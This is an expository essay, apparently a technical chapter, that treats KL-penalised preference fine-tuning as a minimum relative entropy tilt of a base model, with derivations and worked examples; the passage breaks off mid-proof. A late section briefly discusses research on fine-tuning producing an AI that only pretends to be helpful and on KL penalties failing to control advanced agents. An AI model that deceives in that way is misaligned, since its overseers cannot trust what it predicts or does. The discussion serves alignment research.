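# Reading preference fine-tuning as a minimum relative entropy change to a base model

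## Base models, preference fine-tuning and relative entropy

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model to give more of the answers people prefer. Most versions combine a reward for preferred answers with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of that movement is relative entropy, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to compare two probability distributions. Long before large language models existed, statisticians also worked out what a distribution looks like after the smallest change, measured by relative entropy, that makes it meet a new requirement. Together, the penalty and this result suggest reading a fine-tuned model as the old model plus the smallest change that would satisfy certain requirements.

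### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

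The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the model gives "No" probability 0.2 as the first token, and then gives the end marker probability 0.5, the one-word response "No" has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. So for each prompt the model defines a single probability distribution over complete responses, and any number computed from a response, such as its length or a score of 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if not, has an average under that distribution. There are too many possible responses to list, but anyone with access to the model can sample from it and compute the exact probability of each sample.

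The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The last step of a standard language model gives every token non-zero probability, so its support contains every string up to the length limit, including gibberish. In practice, most of those strings are so improbable that no one will ever see them, and some sampling settings shrink the support by discarding unlikely tokens.

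### From pretraining to the KL penalty

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, raising the log-probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but not especially good at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same next-token loss to a smaller set of prompts paired with example responses, which teaches the model to respond like an assistant.

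Preference data come next. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The standard loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

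A score gap of 1 means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. A reward of 3.2, for example, therefore means little without the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

Developers then sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and train the language model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model only approximates human judgement, however, and optimising too hard for its scores makes the language model's responses worse in recognisable ways, a problem called over-optimisation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as symptoms repeated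 text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers.

The common defence is a *KL penalty*. Training maximises the average reward minus a constant β times the relative entropy between the model in training and a fixed *reference model*. In words, training may move probability toward responses that the reference model would rarely give, but only where the extra reward pays for the move. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, while many rival forms of regularisation have come and gone within a model generation. The constant β is the penalty strength: a smaller β allows a larger change. (Lambert writes it as λ, a letter that elsewhere in this subject often stands for something different.)

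"Base model" here means the model before the fine-tuning under study, and "tuned model" means the model after it. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a model fresh from pretraining, but here it may already have gone through supervised fine-tuning. The base model is usually also the reference model, but some developers use an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run as the reference. The penalty then measures distance from that checkpoint, while an auditor may be interested in distance from the base model.

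### Relative entropy

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outputs, relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The relative entropy of $P$ with respect to $Q$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $P$, of the log of how many times more probable each output is under $P$ than under $Q$. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, state that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. By their conventions for zero probabilities, an output that $P$ never gives contributes nothing, and one that $P$ sometimes gives but $Q$ never does makes the relative entropy infinite.

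Relative entropy is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It would be one nat if every output that $P$ can produce were $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. Csiszár and Shields use base-two logarithms, which give the result in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The order of the two distributions matters, and a case with two outcomes is enough to show it. Suppose that on a certain prompt the base model refuses 10% of the time and the tuned model refuses 50% of the time, and look only at whether a response is a refusal. Then

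$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base}) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats},$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tuned}) = 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

The gap becomes infinite when one model gives zero probability to an outcome that the other still produces. If the tuned model never refuses, KL(tuned‖base) is only about 0.11 nats, while KL(base‖tuned) is infinite. The KL penalty uses the order KL(tuned‖reference), so dropping one of the reference model's behaviours can add only a modest penalty, but giving any probability to an output outside the reference model's support makes the penalty infinite.

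Supervised fine-tuning uses relative entropy in the opposite order. Lambert shows that minimising its next-token loss is equivalent to minimising KL(data‖model), because the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. This order penalises a model for giving little probability to what the examples contain.

Authors call one order "forward" and the other "reverse", but they do not agree on which letter goes with which model. In Lambert's chapter, $P$ is the model in training in one passage and the target of training in another, so it is safest to write out the order every time. Relative entropy is also called information divergence, information gain and directed divergence. Some older papers call it cross-entropy, which now means a different quantity in machine learning.

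### Jaynes, Kullback and Csiszár

The idea of a smallest change predates preference fine-tuning. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes asked how to assign probabilities to the states of a system when only a few averages are known, such as its mean energy. Infinitely many distributions share the same averages. Jaynes chose the one with the largest entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon had introduced for communication in 1948. Holmes explains in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that an inference should rest on all the available information and nothing else. Any other choice would add an assumption. Jaynes showed that the standard rules of statistical mechanics follow from this principle, with no further physical argument.

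Maximum entropy starts from ignorance, whereas Solomon Kullback asked what to do when one already has a distribution and then learns that some averages differ from what it implies. He and Richard Leibler had earlier proposed relative entropy for telling statistical populations apart, a problem that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry on *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* calls discrimination. In his 1959 book, Kullback turned the measure into a rule called minimum discrimination information. Of all the distributions with the required averages, the rule chooses the one with the least relative entropy from the starting distribution. When the starting distribution is uniform, this gives Jaynes's answer, as Shore and Johnson (1978) point out in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*.

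Kullback's own applications closely resemble an audit of a language model. Kullback (1974), in *The Information in Contingency Tables*, analysed tables of counts, such as 960 plum-root cuttings sorted by survival, planting time and length. His method constructs the table that matches a chosen set of totals and otherwise stays as close as possible to a starting table. It then measures how far the observed table is from the constructed one. This difference reflects structure in the data that the chosen totals do not capture, and a richer set of totals can account for more of it. Kullback also saw it as a merit that these estimates preserve the features of the data that the hypothesis does not concern.

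What remained was to find out when a closest distribution exists, whether there is only one, and how these distances combine. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated the matter as geometry. The distributions that meet a set of requirements on averages form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them also meets the requirements. Finding the closest member is then a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. Convexity guarantees that there is at most one closest member, and a further condition, that the set contains its own limits, guarantees that one exists so long as some member lies at a finite distance. Relative entropy is not a true distance (it is not even symmetric), but in this setting it behaves like a squared one and obeys a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If the tuned model meets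 the requirements, and the projection is the closest distribution to the base model that also meets them, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\|\text{base}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\|\text{projection}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{projection}\|\text{base}).$$

The last term is the change needed to meet the requirements, and the term before it is the rest of the change. The theorem holds for responses up to a length limit because they form a finite set. Csiszar constructed a case in which the equality fails, but it needs infinitely many requirements on a continuous space.

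Two results support using relative entropy to measure the change. Shore and Johnson proved that it is the only measure, apart from measures that always pick the same distribution as it does, for which different ways of taking the same information into account give the same result. In *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction*, Bec, Le Corre and Garivier (2026) found that, within a broad family of smooth divergences, relative entropy is the only one for which matching the known averages also yields the best approximation to the unknown distribution among the distributions that the method can produce.

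These results concern how one ought to infer a distribution from partial information. They do not show that a training run ends at a minimum relative entropy distribution. The link to fine-tuning comes from the training objective. When the objective includes a KL penalty, its exact optimum is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward, which is the same form that Kullback's rule produces. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this correspondence to treat fine-tuning as updating a prior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps. How close a real run comes to that optimum has to be measured.

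### What were the requirements, and did anything else change?

In the earlier example, the model's refusal rate rose from 10% to 50%. Many distributions over responses have a 50% refusal rate. The one closest to the base model makes every refusal five times as probable as before and multiplies the probability of every other response by 5/9, so the mix of wordings within the refusals and within the answers stays the same. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.51 nats. If an auditor compares the full distributions and finds that KL(tuned‖base) is 0.90 nats, then by the Pythagorean identity the other 0.39 nats come from changes within the refusals or within the answers. The refusals may have become curt, for example, or the answers may have changed in a way nobody was checking for.

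If fine-tuning is the smallest change to a base model that meets certain requirements, we can ask what those requirements were and whether anything else changed. The requirements describe the change, so they don't have to match anything the developers wrote down, and more than one list may fit the same model.

Some evidence suggests that the size of the change affects more than the behaviour that training targeted. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which a model's loss of skill on earlier tasks correlated closely with KL(base‖tuned), with an $R^2$ of 0.96, even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. The correlation comes from one set of training runs, and the usual penalty uses the opposite order, KL(tuned‖base). Still, it is a reason not to assume that moving away from the base model is harmless just because the target behaviour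 looks right.

To apply this reading, an auditor fixes a base model, a tuned model and a set of prompts, and chooses some statistics, meaning numbers computable from a single response. The auditor measures the average of each statistic under both models and works out the smallest change to the base model that would produce the tuned model's averages. The auditor then checks whether the training method was designed to produce a change of that form. Finally, the auditor compares the total change with the part that the chosen averages explain, and looks for what accounts for the rest.

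## Deriving the tilted distribution from the training objective

An auditor can treat fine-tuning as a minimum change only if the optimum of KL-penalised training is one. A few lines of algebra show that it is. We can use the same algebra to calculate how much worse the objective is when training misses the optimum, and to predict how behaviours that nobody rewarded will shift.

### The optimum and the cost of missing it

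Take a single prompt $x$. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model, which here is also the reference model, and let $\pi$ be any candidate for the tuned model. The training objective for this prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

Developers average this over many prompts, but nothing in the objective links the responses to different prompts, so the exact optimum can treat each prompt separately. Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

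$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Its actual total is the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the base model's average of the exponential factor. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, the exponential tilt of the base model:

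$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Replacing the denominator with $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y|x)$ then gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, its objective value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and every other model $\pi$ falls short of that value by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. We call this the shortfall identity.

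A prompt with only three possible responses makes the numbers easy to follow. With β = 1:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.154, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The mean reward rises from 0.50 to 1.064. KL(tuned‖base) is 0.297 nats and KL(base‖tuned) is 0.268 nats.

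The optimum scores log 2.154 = 0.768 on the objective. The untrained base model has no penalty, so it scores its average reward, 0.50. By the shortfall identity, the difference of 0.268 is KL(base‖tuned). A model that always gives C, the best response, gets a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 10 = 2.303, so it scores −0.303, which is lower than the base model's score.

Rewards affect the tuned probabilities only through their differences. Tuning multiplies the odds of C against A by $e^{(2-0)/\beta}$, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes Z but not the tuned probabilities. It is therefore harmless here that training a reward model on preferences leaves this constant undetermined. Doubling both β and every reward also leaves the tuned probabilities unchanged.

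A real network may have no setting of its weights that produces $\pi^*$. By the shortfall identity, the best setting is then the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). A model that never produced C, but kept A and B in the right proportion, would score only 0.42 below the objective's maximum.

### Three problems with the same solution

Developers usually write the objective with a penalty, but the minimum-change reading needs a different problem, in which the average reward is a requirement and KL is the quantity to minimise. The shortfall identity connects the two. Let $m^*$ be the mean reward of the tilted model and $k^*$ its KL from the base model. Setting the two expressions for $J(\pi)$ equal, and using $\beta\log Z = m^* - \beta k^*$, gives for any model

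$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - m^* = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) - k^*\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

Suppose a developer limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ to at most $k^*$ and maximizes mean reward. The first bracket is then zero or negative, so no model within this limit has a mean reward above $m^*$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. Now suppose the developer instead requires a mean reward of at least $m^*$ and minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The left side is then zero or positive, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ must be at least $k^* + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, and $\pi^*$ is again the only solution.

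Three objectives lead to the same model: maximise reward minus β times KL, maximise reward with at most $k^*$ nats of KL, and reach a mean reward of $m^*$ with as little KL as possible. The last is Kullback's rule with one required average. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) link the first two objectives through strong duality, a general theorem of convex optimisation.

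In the example, a model that gives C about 53.2% of the time, A the other 46.8%, and B never also has a mean reward of 1.064. Its KL from the base model is 0.773 nats, compared with 0.297 for $\pi^*$. The extra 0.476 nats is this model's KL from $\pi^*$, by the Pythagorean theorem.

With more than one prompt, the match is between averages over the whole set. A single β maximises average reward for a given average KL, and the KL is larger on prompts where the base model's responses differ widely in reward. Requiring the same mean reward on every prompt would generally need a different β for each prompt.

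The equivalence also needs Z to be finite and the target to be attainable. Z is finite if rewards are finite and responses have a length limit. Without a limit, Z can be infinite. Suppose the base model gives a response of $n$ tokens with probability $2^{-n}$ and the reward is $n$. With β = 1, a policy that always writes $n$ tokens scores $n - n\log 2 \approx 0.31n$, so a longer response is always better and no optimum exists. The penalty grows faster than the reward only if β is above $1/\log 2$, about 1.44.

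As β falls from infinity towards zero, the tilted model's mean reward rises continuously from the base model's mean towards the highest available reward. Each target mean strictly between these two values therefore corresponds to exactly one β. In the example, these are the targets between 0.5 and 2. A mean of exactly 2 requires giving C every time, which the tilted model approaches as β goes to zero but doesn't reach at any positive β. A mean above 2 is impossible. If the target is a minimum and lies below 0.5, the base model already meets it and no change is needed.

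### The gain in reward and the two divergences

Taking logs in the formula for the tilt gives the log-ratio of every response:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

Its average over the tuned model's responses is KL(tuned‖base), and its average over the base model's responses is −KL(base‖tuned). Subtracting one from the other removes log Z and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big].$$

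Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved this identity as their first theorem. In the example, the gain is 1.064 − 0.500 = 0.564 and the two divergences sum to 0.297 + 0.268 = 0.565, which agrees up to rounding. The identity gives the largest reward gain any method can achieve for a given KL, and in their experiments several common training methods gained much less.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\|\text{base})}$ during RLHF, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* listed this among the things its theory did not explain. The two-divergence identity explains it for gentle tilts. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with variance σ², both divergences equal σ²/2β², so the gain is σ²/β, or $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Doubling the gain then takes four times the KL. For other reward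 distributions, the square-root formula is only an approximation. In the example, it gives a gain of 0.517, while the true gain is 0.564. It is less clear whether the identity also explains Bai's curves, because models partway through training may not lie on the optimal path.

### How other behaviours move

Changing the probabilities to raise the reward usually changes other averages too. Let $f$ be any statistic of a response, such as its length. The tuned model weights each response by $w = e^{r/\beta}/Z$ relative to the base model, so the tuned average of $f$ is the base average of $f\,w$. The weights themselves average one under the base model. Therefore

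$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(f,\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues state this in their second theorem for the case where $f$ is another reward, but the proof does not require $f$ to be a reward.

Suppose A is 50 words long, B is 100 and C is 80. Training raises the average length from 68 words to about 79, even if the reward model doesn't score length. The average rises only because the base model's high-scoring responses happened to be longer. If A had been the longest, the same training would have lowered the average.

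Tuning does not change the relative probability of two responses to the same prompt that have equal rewards. Among responses with a given reward, the mix of lengths, tones and topics therefore stays the same, and a statistic can change only because some reward levels have become more common. An auditor who knows the reward can check a suspected side effect by comparing base and tuned responses that have the same prompt and the same reward. If they differ systematically, tilting by that reward cannot explain the difference.

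The covariance is over responses to a single prompt. If hard questions tend to get long answers and low rewards, that correlation across prompts does not affect whether tuning lengthens the answer to a particular question. If a statistic is the same in all of the base model's responses to a prompt, tuning cannot change it for that prompt.

Since every quantity in the formula is an average under the base model, anyone with the reward model can forecast side effects before training. The estimator uses $n$ base responses to a prompt. It divides the average of $f\,e^{r/\beta}$ by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which estimates Z, and then subtracts the average of $f$. The published definition of this estimator swaps the two rewards in the joint term, but the theorem has them right. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the averages are finite. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested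 the estimator with the reward itself as $f$ on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Fewer than a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough. Small values of β needed more, because a few high-reward responses then receive most of the weight in the averages.

### What happens as the tilt gets stronger

The covariance formula compares two endpoints. To follow the path between them, write λ = 1/β for the weight on the reward. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues use λ for the penalty strength itself.) The tilted model is then proportional to $\pi_0 e^{\lambda r}$. Differentiating its log-probability gives

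$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y|x) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r].$$

A response gains probability for as long as its reward is above the current average, and loses it afterwards. Averaging this over responses gives the rate at which any statistic changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(f,r), \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r).$$

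The mean reward therefore rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. Differentiating the variance in the same way gives the third central moment, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[(r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r])^3]$, which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high rewards. So increasing $\lambda$ raises the variance while high rewards are rare and lowers it once they are common.

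| β | Mean reward | Variance | KL(tuned‖base) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.580 | 0.068 | 0.362 |
| 1 | 1.064 | 0.617 | 0.297 | 0.379 |
| 0.5 | 1.587 | 0.387 | 1.061 | 0.268 |
| 0.25 | 1.944 | 0.056 | 2.024 | 0.052 |

At the start, the third central moment is 0.30 and the variance grows. By β = 1, the third central moment has fallen to about −0.06 and the variance is shrinking. The probability of response B starts to fall at the same point, when the mean reward passes B's reward of 1. If B were the only response containing an apology, then with the same reward model, a mildly tuned model would apologise more than the base model and a strongly tuned one would hardly apologise at all. An auditor who tests one checkpoint can't safely assume that further training would move a side effect in the same direction.

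By these rules, KL(tuned‖base) grows with λ at the rate λ × Var(r) and the mean reward at the rate Var(r). At any point on the path, the mean reward therefore rises at a rate of 1/λ = β per extra nat of KL. Setting β = 0.5 in effect moves the model along the path until another nat would add less than half a unit of reward.

### The tilt one token at a time

So far the tilt applies to complete responses, but a language model produces tokens. Let $s$ be the text of a response so far, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ when the base model finishes the response from there. For the empty text, $V$ is just Z. The tuned model's probability of producing a response that begins with $s$ is the sum of $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}/Z$ over all such responses, which equals $\pi_0(s|x)\,V(s)/Z$. Dividing this probability for $s$ plus one more token $a$ by the probability for $s$ gives

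$$\pi^*(a\,|\,x,s) = \pi_0(a\,|\,x,s)\,\frac{V(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Tuning multiplies each next-token probability by the expected value of $e^{r/\beta}$ after that token, divided by the expected value before it. Suppose A begins with "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes". The base model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.40, then continues to B with probability 0.75 or to C with probability 0.25. The expected value after "Yes" is 0.75 × 2.718 + 0.25 × 7.389 = 3.886, so the tuned probability of "Yes" is 0.40 × 3.886/2.154 = 0.721. After "Yes", the probability of B falls to 0.525 and that of C rises to 0.475. The overall tuned probability of B is 0.721 × 0.525 = 0.379, as before.

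A developer generally can't get the same model by making some tokens more likely and others less likely everywhere. A language model computes a score for each token, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities, so adding a constant to the score for "Yes" multiplies its odds by the same factor in every context. The tilt instead changes a token's score by log V(s,a), which depends on everything written so far and on what is likely to follow. If the reward favours exactly one apology, for example, the tilt makes "sorry" more likely until an apology appears and less likely after that. Even a reward that counts a word doesn't reduce to a fixed bonus for that word, because the tilt also favours earlier tokens that tend to lead to it. Calculating V exactly would mean averaging over every possible ending at every step, so developers train a network instead.

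Multiplying the factors for all the tokens in a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The log-ratio of a whole response is therefore $r/\beta - \log Z$, where $\log Z$ is constant for a given prompt. A single token's log-ratio measures only how much that token changed the prospects for a high reward, so a large value doesn't mean that the reward depends directly on that token.

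The exponential average gives high rewards extra weight. After "Yes" the base model's mean reward is 1.25, and $e^{1.25}$ is 3.49, which is less than the exponential average of 3.886. This optimism is justified when the tuned model generates the continuation, because tuning makes the good continuation more likely, but an agent that uses a search engine cannot change what the search engine returns. Discussing how to split the tilt over steps, Korbak warned in *Aligning language models at Anthropic* that expected exponentiated reward makes an agent behave as if the environment would always supply the best next state, however unlikely. The exact KL-penalised optimum avoids this by averaging log V, not V, over the environment's responses. With β = 1, this gives a coin toss between rewards of 0 and 2 its ordinary value of 1, whereas averaging V first and then taking the log would give 1.43.

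### The base model as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and then normalises, so it has the same form as the tilt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* takes the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. If the likelihood is to be the probability of an event, it can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the tuned model.

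In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Software that drew responses from the base model and accepted each one with these probabilities would accept 29% of its draws, and the accepted responses would follow the tuned distribution exactly. So the tuned model is the base model conditional on acceptance. The 29% is the new Z, which Bayesians call the evidence, and the training objective is a lower bound on β times its logarithm. The gap between the objective and this bound's target is β KL(π‖π*). Fitting a model by closing such a gap is called variational inference.

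A hard rule is the special case where the reward is zero for allowed responses and minus infinity for forbidden ones. If responses with swear words are forbidden, the tuned model never swears and keeps the relative odds of all other responses. Finite rewards change the odds without ruling any response out, and a smaller β changes them more. With β = 0.1 the likelihood is $(e^r)^{10}$, as though ten independent judges had each accepted the response. Without the penalty, the optimal model gives only the highest-scoring responses, which the paper calls distribution collapse. The paper argues that the unpenalised objective itself is at fault, because the collapse would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. It also distinguishes choosing the target distribution from approximating it, since a model can behave badly because the target was wrong or because training failed to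 reach it.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues build on this result in *Interactions with other approaches*. They would like fine-tuning to turn a model that predicts text into the same model conditional on some observation, and they call the idea that it does so the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If the reward is the log of a person's estimated probability that a response has some property, then with β = 1 the optimum is the base model conditional on that property. Most rewards have no such clear meaning. They also say that maximising a reward of 1 for a picture with a cat and 0 for one without is equivalent to conditioning on a cat, which is true only as β goes to zero. With β = 1, the odds of a cat rise by a factor of about 2.7, so many pictures without cats may remain.

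### Does it matter that the result is a conditional of the base model?

Korbak, the Bayesian paper's first author, presented it on an online forum. One commenter objected that developers should describe what they want more accurately and then optimise it, and that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". On this view, a developer who wants varied answers should reward variety. Korbak replied that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that human text already contains knowledge and values that a reward model would otherwise have to supply. He added that a good Bayesian should not trust the reward model blindly.

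Another commenter asked about models that act in an environment, where one might want the best action rather than a faithful distribution. Korbak conceded that collapse onto the best action is arguably desirable there. He attributed the disagreement to whether people want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts, and allowed that for a decision-maker, staying close to the base model may be useful only as a means to an end. That seems right, but the quality of the reward also matters. If the reward is exact and variety isn't needed, the penalty in the example reduces the reward by 0.94 of the 2 available units with no benefit. If the reward has errors, some of those units may not reflect real improvement.

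Hubinger and colleagues consider the conditional important for safety because they want to know what the model is predicting. They argue that training for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both could earn the same reward. So calling the trained model a conditional of the base model does little to establish what it is predicting. The mathematical result doesn't resolve this, because any reward with an upper limit, including a reward for deception, makes the optimum a conditional of the base model.

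Hubinger and colleagues also disagree with Korbak about training without an explicit KL penalty. Korbak said that stopping early or limiting the size of each update works as an implicit KL penalty and can still count as updating a prior. They doubt that the formal result covers these methods, although they suspect the difference matters little in practice. They are right about the formal result, because its derivation requires the penalty to be in the objective, and a model can have a small KL divergence from the base model without being an exponential tilt of it.

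A conditional can also be only as safe as the base model's rarer behaviours. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, point out that a method that targets a tilt of a frozen reference model can only preserve or reweight the modes already in it. That limits what training can add, but a language model's support includes a great deal that nobody wants. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty towards a Bayesian predictive model does not reliably control an advanced agent. The tilt formula shows how small a change can make a rare behaviour common. If the base model does something once in a thousand responses, making it certain takes a relative entropy of 6.9 nats from the base model, and a reward advantage of 7β over everything else makes it happen more than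 half the time.

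## Stating a behavioural change as a moment constraint

Any tuned model with the same support as its base is an exponential tilt of that base. If the reward of each response is its log-ratio and β = 1, multiplying the base probabilities by the exponential of the reward gives the tuned probabilities exactly, with Z = 1. The same construction works for a model damaged by random noise added to its weights. We therefore learn nothing from calling a tuned model a tilt until we restrict what the tilt may depend on.

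The claim becomes testable if the auditor uses only a few statistics and chooses them before looking at the log-ratios. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A tilt by the reward has one adjustable number, λ, while three probabilities that sum to one have two, so the tilt cannot produce most tuned models. For any λ, the square of B's probability divided by the product of A's and C's stays at its base value of 0.30²/(0.60 × 0.10) = 1.5. If an auditor measures tuned probabilities of 0.336, 0.264 and 0.400, the mean reward is 1.064, the same as for the tilt with β = 1, but the ratio is 0.52, so something other than the reward has shaped the change.

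If the auditor adds a second statistic, such as whether the response is B, two multipliers fit the three probabilities perfectly and no test remains. Long lists of statistics can do the same on real models. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) points out that if a list of features is rich enough, matching their averages forces the whole distribution to match. That is desirable in training, but in an audit such a list would account for any change. Choosing statistics late is also risky, because the log-ratio is itself a statistic of a single response and accounts for the whole change on its own.

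### The constraint theorem

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied Kullback's rule to language models. They write $a$ for the base model, $c$ for any distribution that meets the requirements, and $p$ for the one closest to $a$. Each requirement sets the average of a statistic $\phi_i$ to a target value. Their theorem, which restates results from Csiszár and Shields, assumes a finite set of responses, all with non-zero base probability. If at least one distribution meets all the requirements, then exactly one of them has the smallest KL(c‖a), and it has the form

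$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x\in X_C]\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\phi_i(x)\Big).$$

Here $X_C$ is the set of responses that at least one qualifying distribution can produce, and the factor $\mathbb{1}[x\in X_C]$ gives all other responses probability zero. The factor matters only for extreme targets. For example, if every response must be about sport, it rules out responses about cookery. For targets strictly inside the attainable range, $X_C$ contains every response and $p$ is an ordinary tilt with finite multipliers. Even for extreme targets, ordinary tilts can come as close to $p$ as we like.

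The theorem also includes the Pythagorean identity, and the formula for $p$ gives a short proof of it for every qualifying $c$. The log of $p(x)/a(x)$ is $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x) - \log Z$ for every response in $X_C$. Its average under $p$ is KL(p‖a). Its average under $c$ is the same number, because $c$ and $p$ agree on the average of every $\phi_i$ and $c$ never produces anything outside $X_C$. Therefore

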